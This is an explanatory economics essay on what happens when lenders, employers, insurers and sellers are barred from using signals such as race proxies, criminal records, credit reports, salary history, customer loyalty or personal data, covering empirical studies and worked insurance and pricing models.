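American lenders may not use race to decide who gets a mortgage or at what rate. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked what happens to different racial groups when lenders keep to that rule but switch to better statistical methods. They predicted defaults on US mortgages, first with traditional models and then with machine learning.

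A machine-learning model could affect racial groups differently for two reasons. It might infer an applicant's race from combinations of permitted variables, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it might just describe the link between permitted variables and default more accurately, which they call flexibility. Suppose default becomes much more common below a certain income. A model that fits a straight line spreads this extra risk over everyone, while a flexible one assigns it to the people below that income. A group with more of its members in that range will pay more, even if the model has learned nothing about race.

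Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning models. When Fuster and colleagues simulated a lending market, the models widened the differences in interest rates between racial groups, and their flexibility explained most of the change. Lenders would probably approve more applicants from every group, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

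Removing proxies for race would therefore do little to reduce most of this gap, which comes from incomes, debts and similar facts that lenders may use openly, much as women in the earlier smoking example paid more because more of them smoked. But this result is a projection from past loans, and real lenders use other data in their models and face competition that the simulation simplifies.

### Criminal records

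Many American job application forms used to include a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws make employers remove the box and delay the question, often until after a conditional offer. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, count 37 states with such a law for public employers and 15 with one for private employers.

An employer can still reject an applicant once it learns of a conviction, so these laws mainly affect who gets an interview. Because interviews take time, an employer that is sure to reject people with records has a reason to guess who they are and avoid interviewing them.

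Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested whether employers use race to make that guess. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. They assigned race, which they conveyed through names, and criminal records at random. Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, gives the share of applications that led to a callback:

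| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law, with a record | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Before the law, no record | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| After the law, record hidden | 10.3% | 14.8% |

White applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. White men with records gained the most, Black men with records gained a little, and Black men without records lost about a quarter of their callbacks.

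The 10.3% callback rate for Black applicants in the table is what one would expect if employers believed that 57% of those applicants had records. Employers treated white applicants as if none did. NELP's *Ban-the-Box "Statistical Discrimination" Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions*, from an advocacy group that supports these laws, cites data in which 18.5% of Black men and 15.7% of white men had a conviction by age 22. Employers who knew those figures would have called back 12.4% of Black applicants and 13.3% of white ones, and the gap would have stayed at 7%.

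Other figures imply a larger difference between the groups. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) cites an estimate that a Black man born in 2001 has a 32% chance of going to prison at some point, compared with 6% for a white man. If employers had used those figures, the gap would have grown to 18%, still far below 43%. Agan and Starr likewise conclude that employers relied on "exaggerated impressions" of the difference in conviction rates.

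NELP argues that the problem is therefore racial discrimination, not the laws. Discrimination is the cause, but a lawmaker deciding whether to hide applicants' records has to deal with employers who hold these beliefs, and a clean record on the form had been correcting those beliefs.

Doleac and Hansen measured employment rather than callbacks, using national survey data from 2004 to 2014 to compare places that adopted the laws at different times. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. It fell by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men, though that result was only marginally statistically significant. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job, and so did white men where the law covered private firms. This pattern suggests that employers were avoiding the groups they thought most likely to have recent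 convictions, since an employer that simply disliked Black workers would have had no reason to hire more of the older ones.

Later work has made the employment result much less certain. Kaestner and Wang extended the data to 2019 and found no significant effect over the whole period. The estimated effect on young Black men's employment was a fall of three to four points up to 2014 and a rise of two points after that. The early fall came mostly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Those laws cover so few employers that these employers would have had to change their hiring enormously to reduce employment among all young Black men by that much. Kaestner and Wang suspect that the original finding was spurious, though they also note that unemployment was lower in the later years, which makes it harder for employers to rule out whole groups.

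Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. Doleac and Hansen's result still held in their original survey, but a much larger survey showed no effect, and the difference between the two estimates was statistically significant. Burton and Wasser couldn't explain the difference by who was in each sample or how the surveys weighted answers. Since the larger survey was better able to detect an effect of the original size, its null result should count at least as much as the original finding.

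These findings are consistent with the callback experiment, which randomly assigned race and records and covered employers that had removed the question. A law may strongly affect the firms that obey it but have little effect on employment overall, and many other employers kept the question. Kaestner and Wang cite a study of the Minneapolis-St Paul area in which 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016, although the law forbade it. Employers can also run a background check early without telling anyone.

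Researchers have also had trouble finding benefits for people with criminal records. Agan lists two studies that linked criminal records to employment data. In Seattle the law made no difference to the employment of people with records, and in Massachusetts it slightly reduced it. Shoag and Veuger, however, found that employment rose in high-crime neighbourhoods relative to low-crime ones. Doleac and Hansen point out that the mix of people living in these neighbourhoods may have changed, and that the analysis did not control for residents' demographic characteristics.

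In the newest study, *Testing Common Causality of Covariates*, Karim (2026) examined job quality using data from 2010 to 2023. He found that laws covering private employers raised wages among private-sector workers, and he found some evidence that these workers moved into more skilled occupations. Private employment fell slightly, and Karim found little sign that the effects differed by race. If the fall in employment was mostly among low-paid workers, average wages would have risen without anyone getting a raise, so the wage result is weaker evidence of a benefit than it looks. However, one of Karim's measures of job quality still improved when he included unemployed people.

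### Employers' credit checks

In 2010, about 60% of surveyed American employers checked the credit reports of at least some applicants. By 2021, eleven states and several cities had restricted the practice. Black applicants have worse credit on average, so lawmakers expected the bans to help them.

Bartik and Nelson (2025) found the opposite in *Deleting a Signal*. The bans reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 3 percentage points. They argue that a ban's effect on a group depends less on the group's average credit than on how precise credit reports are compared with the other evidence employers have about that group.

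A simplified example shows why. Ability follows the same bell curve in two groups of applicants, and an employer hires anyone whose ability it expects to be at least one standard deviation above average. Interviews account for half of the variation in ability in the first group but only a fifth in the second, perhaps because interviewers find the second group's manner or background harder to read. Adding a credit check that is equally informative about both groups raises these shares to 60% and 43%.

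With credit checks, the employer hires 98 of every 1,000 applicants from the first group and 63 from the second. Without them, it hires 79 and 13. The second group's ability hasn't changed, but the employer can no longer tell the group's best applicants from its average ones. If the employer must fill a fixed number of jobs, it will lower its standard, and the first group may gain from the ban.

Bartik and Nelson estimate that interviews and other screening tools are noisier for Black applicants. An earlier version of *Deleting a Signal* also reports that involuntary job losses among newly hired Black workers rose by 4 percentage points. The increase fits the explanation, because an employer with poorer evidence makes more hires it later regrets.

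Yet the bans seem to have helped people with bad credit. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) followed unemployed people in a national survey from 2008 to 2013. The survey didn't include credit reports, so the study identified people likely to have bad credit by whether their household had recently failed to meet its essential expenses, which was true of 27% of the unemployed sample. In a separate survey, people who had great difficulty paying their bills were three times as likely as others to have a poor credit score.

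After a ban, these people found jobs at a 28% higher rate than similar people in states without one. Friedberg and colleagues calculate from this that they started work about seven weeks earlier, though a 28% higher rate would shorten an average 26-week search by just under six weeks. The improvement began only once the bans took effect. It appeared only among people looking for the kinds of jobs the bans covered, which makes a coincidence less likely. Their new jobs also lasted longer.

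Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change in the rate at which everyone else found jobs, but their data can't rule out a fall of about 10%, which would be enough to cancel the whole gain. They also had too few Black job seekers in the states with bans to test Bartik and Nelson's result. Both findings can be true, because many Black applicants have good credit and many people with bad credit are white.

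Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020), in *"No More Credit Score"*, give the clearest evidence of what employers used instead of credit checks. After the bans, employers ran fewer checks, and employment rose in neighbourhoods with the lowest average credit scores. It fell, relative to other places, in neighbourhoods with somewhat higher but still below-average scores. Employers also began to ask more often for a college degree or previous experience in job advertisements. People under 22 did relatively badly, as one would expect when employers put more weight on experience, and so did Black workers.

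Some employers may have responded to bans on credit checks by offering fewer jobs. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2020) compared advertised vacancies in occupations that the bans covered with those in exempt occupations, where workers could easily embezzle or steal from customers. Vacancies in the covered occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to the exempt ones. The fall was smaller where employers had other information about applicants to rely on.

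One argument for these bans doesn't depend on moving jobs from one group to another. Corbae and Glover (2024), in *Employer Credit Checks*, model an economy in which productive workers are less likely to default, so credit reports help employers choose. But someone with bad credit then struggles to find a job, and without a job she can't repair her credit. A ban frees people from this poverty trap, but it also worsens the matches between workers and jobs. The faster job-finding that Friedberg and colleagues observed would fit such a trap, although simple redistribution would produce it too.

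### Salary history

Several American states and cities forbid employers to ask applicants about their past pay, and these bans seem to have helped the people they were meant to help. James Bessen, Chen Meng and Erich Denk compared places with and without such bans in *Perpetuating Inequality* (2020) and found that pay for people changing jobs rose by about 5%, and by more for women (8%) and African Americans (13%). Employers also became more likely to state the pay in their job advertisements.

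A past salary partly reflects how productive an applicant is, but an employer can also use it to estimate how low an offer the applicant might accept. An employer that can't make that estimate has to base its offer on what the job is worth to it. A woman whose last employer underpaid her can then negotiate without the next employer knowing her old salary.

Applicants can usually still volunteer their salaries, so this ban could unravel through disclosure. In a 2020 survey of American workers by Amanda Agan, Bo Cowgill and Laura Gee, about a quarter said they would reveal their pay without being asked, 17% said they would refuse even if asked, and the rest would reveal it only on request. With most people staying silent unless asked, an employer can't infer much from silence. Employers could infer more if well-paid applicants learned that volunteering their pay gets them better offers.

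### How good were the substitutes?

Lenders and employers were free to use almost all of these substitutes before the bans, so a firm that was already making the best use of its information could only become less accurate when it lost some. Chile's banks became less accurate, and the rise in job losses among newly hired Black workers suggests that American employers did too. A firm might not lose accuracy if it had been misreading the banned information. Friedberg and colleagues found that financially distressed people kept their jobs for longer after the bans, which suggests that some employers had been wrong to reject them over their credit reports.

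Fairness depended on what lenders and employers used in place of the barred information. Chile's banks used other facts about each applicant's finances. This disadvantaged people with short borrowing histories, though they could lengthen those histories by repaying loans. Employers that lost access to credit reports asked for degrees and experience, which take years to acquire and which school-leavers lack. Employers that lost access to criminal records used race, which nobody can change and which the law forbids them to use. Race was also the least accurate substitute, because employers greatly overestimated how many Black applicants had records.

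Adding a signal has had the reverse effect. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Abigail Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers tested workers for drugs, with the largest gains among low-skilled Black men. The tests let men who did not use drugs prove it to employers who had assumed they did, though many people had expected the tests to hurt this group. However, Autor and Scarborough found that one large company hired more productive workers after introducing personality tests, but the racial mix of its staff stayed the same.

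These results suggest improving the evidence about people whom firms find hard to judge, rather than removing evidence about everyone. In the US mortgage market, credit scores are less precise for disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimate that making the scores equally precise for all groups would shrink the gap in approval rates by about half.

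## What changes when the banned signal predicts willingness to pay?

An employer that knows an applicant's last salary can guess the lowest offer she might accept, and sellers look for similar clues about how much a customer would pay. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people with low phone batteries more for the same ride because they might have no other way home.

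A low battery on a rider's phone doesn't make the ride cost more to provide, so a ban on pricing by it would not cause adverse selection and could not unravel the market that way. Such a ban mainly affects how firms compete.

### Two competing firms

Suppose two online grocers, A and B, sell a weekly box that costs $50 to supply. Together they have 1,000 customers, each willing to pay up to $90 for a box from the grocer they prefer. Customers' preferences are spread evenly, from those who would pay $16 more for A's box than for B's to those who would pay $16 more for B's.

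If each grocer has to charge everybody the same price, both charge $66. A could win 31 customers from B by cutting its price by $1, but the $15 it earned on each of them would not make up for losing $1 on each of its 500 existing customers.

Suppose both grocers know every customer's preference and can set a separate price for each customer. B will go as low as $50 to win a customer who prefers A by $6, so A can charge her at most $56. Prices range from $50 to $66, and almost everybody pays less than the single price.

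If only A sets individual prices, B has to choose one price for everyone before A responds. B's best price is $58, and it keeps only the 250 customers who like B most.

| | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sets individual prices | $8,000 | $8,000 | $66 |
| Only A does | $9,000 | $2,000 | $61 |
| Both do | $4,000 | $4,000 | $58 |

Each grocer earns more by setting individual prices, whatever the other does, but when both do so, their profits halve. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, found this pattern in a model of two firms, where individual pricing was the only equilibrium even though profits could be higher with uniform prices. A ban would double both grocers' profits and raise their average price by $8.

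The result depends on how the firms compete. In a later paper with the same main title, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, the firm with individual prices moves first instead of second. If customers' maximum willingness to pay is low, there are then two equilibria, one in which both firms charge uniform prices and one in which neither does. The example also assumes that both grocers know their customers equally well. If one has much better data than the other, the middle row of the table is a closer match.

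Firms in such a market might welcome a ban or try to agree on one themselves. Competitive insurers gain little from a pact to ignore a signal of cost, but each grocer would earn an extra $4,000 a week from a pact to charge everyone the same price. A regulator therefore has more reason to be suspicious of a voluntary agreement among the grocers than among the insurers.

### One dominant seller

A seller without rivals doesn't have to compete for customers. Suppose one grocer serves a town where 100 people would pay up to $60 for the box, 100 up to $70 and 100 up to $80. The box still costs $50 to supply. The table compares outcomes under a ban with outcomes under two signals the grocer might use. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay.

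| | Price | Buyers | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals banned | $70 | 200 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Signal reveals each person's limit | $60, $70 or $80 | 300 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Signal sorts people into two groups | $60 or $70 | 300 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Banning the fully revealing signal saves the keenest customers $10 each, but the 100 people who would pay only $60 go without.

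The signal in the last row puts those 100 people in a group with half of the $70 customers and half of the $80 customers. The grocer maximizes its profit by charging this group $60 and everybody else $70. It would earn the same from this group at $70, so the example assumes that it picks the lower price. Banning this signal helps nobody, raises the price for 100 customers, and prices out another 100.

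*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proved that extra information about a monopolist's customers can lead to any combination of profit and consumer surplus that meets three conditions: consumer surplus isn't negative, the seller earns at least its single-price profit, and the total is no more than efficient trade would create. In this town, consumer surplus could be anything from zero to $2,000. Whether a ban would help a dominant seller's customers therefore depends on what the signal reveals.

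### Experiments with personal prices

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra used a randomised pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose paying customers are employers, to train a machine-learning model that set personal prices. They then tested those prices on real customers. The site had been charging too little, and the best single price would have raised its profit by 55%. Personal prices added another 19%. They reduced total consumer surplus compared with the best single price, but more than 60% of customers gained. Under a ban on personal prices, the site could still have made the 55% gain.

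In their 2017 working paper, Dubé and Misra simulated giving the firm more or less detailed data. Consumer surplus did not steadily rise or fall as the data became more detailed, so a rule that removes only some of the data may not help customers. Because the experiment changed only one company's prices, it can't show whether rivals that also set personal prices would compete as hard as Thisse and Vives predict.

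A study of ride-hailing, summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, had similar results. In its simulations, personalised prices raised the platform's profit by about 8% and drivers' profits by 13%. Consumer surplus fell by 2% to 3%, although 62.5% of riders were better off. The losers were riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait. The researchers attributed most of the harm to market power rather than the use of customer data.

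### Britain's ban on charging loyal customers more

The closest large test of a ban comes from British home and car insurance. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices, then raised the price each year for those who renewed, a practice called price walking. Years with the same insurer signalled that a customer was unlikely to switch. According to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, estimated that about six million people who didn't shop around could save £1.2 billion a year, or £200 each, by paying the average premium for their risk.

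Since 1 January 2022, an insurer may not charge a renewing customer more than it would charge an equivalent new one. Insurers can still price by risk, so the rule gives low-risk customers no new reason to leave. This matters in car insurance because long-standing customers tend to be safer, so length of stay also predicts cost.

For the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) collected data on about a tenth of the policies of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, which had roughly 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market. The table shows average premiums, not adjusted for inflation.

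| | New customers | Renewing customers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019 to 2021 | £177 | £272 | £249 |
| Home, 2022 to early 2024 | £222 | £272 | £261 |
| Motor, 2019 to 2021 | £458 | £437 | £445 |
| Motor, 2022 to early 2024 | £569 | £460 | £498 |

In home insurance, renewing customers paid £95 more than new customers before the ban and £49 more after it. In motor insurance, new and renewing customers had paid similar prices before the ban, but insurers earned more on renewing customers because they cost less to insure. After the ban, new customers paid £109 more than renewing ones. In both markets, insurers' expected profit margins still rose the longer a customer stayed, but much less steeply than before.

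These averages can't show what the ban did to the overall level of prices, because repair costs rose sharply in the same years. Nor was there a group of exempt insurers to use for comparison. Chan and colleagues instead compared policies by how much the ban forced their sellers to change:

1. They grouped policies with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover.
2. For each group, they measured how steeply the profit margin had risen with length of stay before 2022.
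3. They checked that prices in groups with more and less price walking had followed the same trend before the ban.
4. They attributed any difference in trend after the ban to the new rules.

By this method, the rules lowered motor premiums by £6.63 per policy, or just over 1%, with an uncertainty range of £0.68 to £12.59. That would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA forecast. Chan and colleagues found no significant effect on home insurance prices.

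The method could miss the effect that Thisse and Vives predict. It compares other companies' prices with those of insurers that had never used price walking. If those insurers raised their prices after the ban because they no longer had to match rivals' bargain offers, the increases would look like savings at the other companies, and the £6.63 would be too high. Average premiums fell between the last quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, by 6% for motor insurance and 7% for combined home policies. This is evidence against a large immediate rise across the market, but it is weak because it covers only one quarter's change and has no comparison group.

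Insurers also have ways to keep charging loyal customers more. An insurer can start a new brand with low prices, raise them once the brand has enough customers, and then repeat this with another brand. It can also sell new customers a cheap basic policy while existing customers stay on a more expensive one. The comparison site Go.Compare counted almost three times as many basic car policies as before the ban. Chan and colleagues could not tell how much of this growth came from insurers avoiding the ban, because household budgets were tight and some people wanted cheaper cover.

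Insurers can also use proxies. An insurer may earn a higher margin on some kinds of customer, such as people who buy directly instead of through a comparison site, as long as new and renewing customers of that kind pay the same. If the people it charges more are also less likely to switch, loyal customers still pay more on average, and the FCA does not treat this as a breach.

### Laws against surveillance pricing

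American lawmakers have gone further by restricting the use of personal data to set individual prices, a practice they call surveillance pricing. Maryland was the first state to do so for food, with a law signed in April 2026, according to Skadden's *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026). Since 1 October that law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026), has barred food delivery services and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge someone a higher price for most groceries.

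Connecticut's law took effect on the same day and covers retailers and food delivery services. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) lets them charge different prices if their costs differ, so the ban need not cause adverse selection. It exempts insurers and banks, so it would not stop an insurer from price walking. Most other businesses may still use personal data to raise a price they advertise online, but they must tell the customer.

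New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries in July. It applies to data collected online and in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also stopped shops from installing new electronic price labels for a year, PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports. Seattle's ban became law in October. New York City's council approved one on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New York State's legislature passed a similar bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

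Discounts are the hardest part of these laws to write. Maryland forbids only higher prices, so a shop might post a price of $5 and use personal data to send some customers a $1 coupon. The advocacy group Consumer Reports said Maryland's law had "too many industry-friendly loopholes". Connecticut requires sellers to publish the terms of most discounts and offer them to everyone who qualifies, but it separately exempts service discounts meant to keep a customer from leaving. A delivery company could therefore offer a lower price to someone who seems about to cancel and charge a loyal customer the full amount. Consumer Reports wants Connecticut to tighten its exemptions so that businesses can't secretly profile people.

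Tighter rules would close the loophole, but they could also weaken competition. In the two-grocer example, prices fell because each grocer could offer a private discount to people who preferred the other. A grocer that must offer the same discount to everybody would earn less from the customers it already had, so it would offer a smaller discount to attract its rival's customers.

The Maryland and Connecticut bans are only two months old, so nobody can yet measure their effect on prices. Smalley adds that there is little public evidence of how widely companies use surveillance pricing. In October the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Without a record of the prices people paid before the bans, later studies will have little to compare new prices with.

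### When rivals share a pricing tool

Laws on rent-setting software address a different problem. Competing landlords can send their rents and vacancies to the same company, whose software recommends a rent to each of them. Even without any information about the tenant, the software can raise rents if it leads landlords to stop undercutting each other.

In the grocery example, a shared tool that maximised the two grocers' combined profit would charge every customer $90, the most they would pay. A ban on personal data would not change the price, because the tool doesn't need that data to charge everyone $90. A ban on the shared tool would restore competition and lower the price to $66, or to an average of $58 if the grocers could still set individual prices.

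In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that relies on landlords' private data. Since December 2025, New York State has barred landlords from setting rents with software that combines information from several landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry and bars firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software company RealPage agreed with the US Justice Department to stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents. Rents also depend on interest rates, new building and local demand, so a simple before-and-after comparison in one city or state would not isolate the effect of any of these rules.

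Laws against personal prices and laws against shared pricing tools can work against each other. Rivals can easily watch and match a single public price, while private discounts are hard to detect, so banning personal prices may make it easier for firms to avoid competing even without shared software. Rules against shared tools do not stop a landlord from using its own records to guess how large a rent increase a tenant would accept before moving out.

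## Who gains, who loses, and what works better than a ban?

When a signal predicts cost, banning it transfers money from customers who look safe to customers who look risky. People who already know their risk can tell whether they gain or lose. For people who don't know it yet, the same transfer insures them against reclassification risk.

### Before and after people know their risk

In the earlier two-group example, everyone had wealth of 100, a possible loss of 64 and utility equal to the square root of money. Suppose a person is equally likely to turn out a low risk, with a 10% chance of the loss, or a high risk, with a 40% chance. If insurers may use a signal that reveals which she is, full cover will cost her 6.40 or 25.60, leaving her with 93.60 or 74.40. If everybody pays the same price, full cover costs 16 and she keeps 84 for certain. The average is 84 either way, but her expected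 utility when insurers use the signal is

0.5 × √93.60 + 0.5 × √74.40 = 9.15

This is what she would get from a guaranteed 83.72, so she would give up 0.28 to have the common price. A more cautious person would give up more.

Once she learns that she is a low risk, she will pay at most 7.84 for full cover, so she will refuse to pay 16. The pool she wanted before she knew her risk therefore lasts only if she can't leave it. The table shows the guaranteed sum of money that each arrangement is worth to somebody who doesn't yet know her risk.

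| | 50% turn out high risks | 5% turn out high risks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers use the signal | 83.72 | 92.59 |
| Ban with compulsory full cover | 84.00 | 92.64 |
| Ban alone | 83.25 | 91.65 to 92.44 |

The last row gives a range because theories differ on how insurers react to their rivals. In both populations, the ban alone is worse than no ban, even for someone judging it before she knows her risk, because she would get little cover if she turned out to be a low risk.

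A ban alone can still do better when high risks are very rare. Hoy proved this in 2006, according to *When is utilitarian welfare higher under insurance risk pooling?* (Chatterjee, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021). In this example, if 1% of people are high risks and insurers behave as Wilson assumed, the ban does better by a tiny margin.

People can sometimes buy protection against reclassification without a ban. Suppose everyone costs $200 to insure this year, and a quarter of them will develop a condition that raises their cost to $600 next year. Leaving interest aside, an insurer can charge customers $300 now and promise to renew at $200 whether or not they develop the condition. The extra $100 from each customer pays for the $400 shortfall on one customer in four. Healthy customers have no reason to leave next year, because no rival can profitably charge them less than $200.

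Dionne and Rothschild cite work by Pauly and others showing that such guaranteed renewal can fully insure people against reclassification. They also cite Hendel and Lizzeri, who found that simple versions work poorly for people who can't easily borrow to pay the higher early premiums. Guaranteed renewal also can't help with a signal like sex, because nobody can buy a policy before it is known.

The case for pooling is weaker when the signal reflects behaviour people choose. If smokers pay more for insurance, some may smoke less, and a ban on pricing by smoking status removes that incentive. But pricing by people's choices can be wasteful. Dionne and Rothschild describe a model by Polborn in which low-risk drivers tend to prefer certain car colours. Insurers charge less for cars in those colours, so other drivers buy them despite preferring another colour, and the switch makes nobody safer.

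### Making the same transfer without a ban

Crocker and Snow called bans inefficient because a tax or social insurance could make the same transfer while insurers kept using the signal.

In the Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence version of the example with 5% high risks, a ban cut the high risks' price for full cover from 25.60 to 16.18 and left low risks with 35.1 of cover for 4.01. Crocker and Snow showed that taxes on insurance contracts could improve on this. The government would let insurers use the signal, charge a tax of 0.50 on each policy sold to a low risk, and use the money to pay 9.42 towards each policy sold to a high risk. High risks would still pay 16.18. Low risks would pay 6.90 for full cover, which would leave them with 93.10 for certain, compared with a certainty equivalent of 92.87 under the ban.

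Casey Rothschild's 2011 paper reaches the same result with partial social insurance, which Dionne and Rothschild consider simple to implement. The argument starts with the ban in place:

1. The government insures everybody for 33.05 of the loss at a compulsory premium of 3.80, which is the average cost. This moves 0.50 from each low risk and 9.42 to each high risk, as the ban did.
2. Private insurers sell the rest. High risks pay 12.38 to cover their remaining 30.95, or 16.18 in total. Low risks buy another 2.05 of cover for about 0.20. Everyone has the same cover at the same total price as before, but the private policies no longer contain any subsidy.
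3. The government lifts the ban. Low risks can now insure their whole remaining loss for 3.10, which brings their total to 6.90 for full cover. High risks pay what they paid before.

If the signal only sorts people into a safer and a riskier group, the last step benefits the safer group and leaves the riskier group no better or worse off. The government doesn't have to know who is high-risk, how informative the signal is or what insurers pay to obtain it.

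The government does have to know how large the ban's cross-subsidy is. In this example, any amount of social insurance from about 33 to 48 leaves both groups at least as well off as the ban. With only 20, high risks would pay 19.90 for full cover, 3.72 more than under the ban. A government that has never had a ban can't observe the subsidy a ban would create. Dionne and Rothschild therefore urge "extreme caution" in applying the argument to genetic testing, where the technology is changing quickly. They also see no obvious equivalent of the scheme for markets in which people decide whether to learn their risk.

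The government also has to enact the scheme. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that governments always choose bans, because bans are easier to pass or to administer. In the example, repealing the ban without the social insurance would only raise the price for high risks back to 25.60.

### When fewer policies cover more losses

Some defenders of bans question whether a fall in the number of insured people is a good measure of harm. *Loss Coverage as a Public Policy Objective for Risk Classification Schemes* (Thomas, 2008) proposed considering loss coverage, the share of the population's expected losses that insurance pays for. When high-risk people buy more insurance and low-risk people buy less, loss coverage can rise even as the number of policies falls.

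*Insurance Loss Coverage and Social Welfare*, by Hao, Macdonald and colleagues, gives an example with 1,600 low-risk people, who each have a 1% chance of a loss, and 400 high-risk people, who each have a 4% chance. That makes 16 expected losses a year in each group. When each person's price equals their own expected cost, half of each group buys insurance, so 16 of the 32 expected losses are covered. When everyone is charged the same price, 200 low-risk people drop out and 75 more high-risk people buy. This removes 2 expected losses from coverage and adds 3, so insurance now covers 17.

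The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. In this example, the share of a group that buys is

0.5 × (the group's expected cost / price) ^ elasticity

Hao and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.435. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to higher values.

| | Price per $100 of cover | Low risks insured | High risks insured | Losses covered |
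|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based prices | $1 or $4 | 800 | 200 | 16 |
| One price, elasticity 0.435 | $1.94 | 600 | 275 | 17 |
| One price, elasticity 1 | $2.50 | 320 | 320 | 16 |
| One price, elasticity 1.5 | $3.00 | 154 | 308 | 14 |

If both groups have the same constant elasticity of demand, pooling them at a common price increases loss coverage when that elasticity is below 1 and reduces it when it is above 1. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the same condition determines whether pooling raises social welfare. They measure welfare as the expected utility of someone who doesn't know which member of the population she will be, which is also the viewpoint from which insurance against reclassification is desirable. If elasticities differ between groups, pooling still raises welfare as long as they are all below 1 and the high risks' elasticities are at least as large as the low risks'.

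Estimates for life insurance meet the main condition. Hao and colleagues cite one estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for American policies renewed each year, and another of 0.66 from a questionnaire. But nobody seems to have made separate estimates for high and low risks, which Chatterjee and colleagues say are needed to apply their results fully.

In the standard model, everyone is risk-averse and buys full cover at a fair price. Insurance already covers every loss before the ban, so the ban can't raise loss coverage. Hao and colleagues assume instead that attitudes to risk vary, and that some people like risk or ignore it. This fits markets where many people are uninsured. But people may also go without life insurance because nobody depends on their income, and then covering more losses is a less obvious benefit.

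The welfare result also assumes that premiums are small compared with wealth, so Chatterjee and colleagues say it does not apply to health insurance and life insurance at older ages. It also assumes that insurers sell only full cover. If insurers can offer low-risk customers a policy with less cover, a ban may lead high-risk and low-risk customers to buy different policies instead of paying a common price.

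### How redesigned contracts shrink the transfer

Finkelstein and colleagues estimated how much of a transfer could remain after such a response in Britain's market for retirement annuities, which savers then had to buy. They used records of 12,160 people who bought an annuity at 65 from one large insurer. Their model divides buyers into a short-lived type, who can expect to live another 8.8 years, and a long-lived type, who can expect to live another 23.2. About 61% of the men and 82% of the women are the long-lived type.

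If insurers had to sell everyone the same annuity, with a constant, inflation-adjusted income, unisex pricing would give each woman the equivalent of 7.1% more retirement savings, at men's expense. But insurers can also offer an annuity that pays more in the early years and less later. Short-lived people lose little by choosing it, while long-lived people mostly prefer the steady income. Since more men than women are short-lived, offering both annuities lets many men avoid subsidising women, even if insurers don't ask about sex.

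| Buyers' aversion to risk | Gain per woman, one fixed annuity | Gain per woman, redesigned annuities |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| High | 7.1% | 4.1% |

The redesign therefore removes between about 40% and 70% of the transfer. These figures assume equal numbers of men and women and use the Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence outcome, which involves the least redistribution of the outcomes in the study. When women make up 30% of buyers, close to their real share, each woman gains 4.8% at the medium level of risk aversion, because more men share the cost.

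The size of the transfer also depends on whether buyers can save in secret. If they can't, insurers can offer short-lived people an annuity with payments that stay level until a very old age and then drop sharply. Short-lived people lose almost nothing from the drop, but it deters anyone who expects to reach that age. The two types then separate completely, and the ban transfers nothing. If buyers can save in secret, a long-lived person can take this annuity and put money aside for the drop, so insurers have to start cutting the payments earlier.

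British insurers mostly sold annuities with level payments, and a few with rising payments. Neither matches the falling payments in the model, so the simulation shows how far insurers could go in redesigning annuities, and real insurers may not have gone that far.

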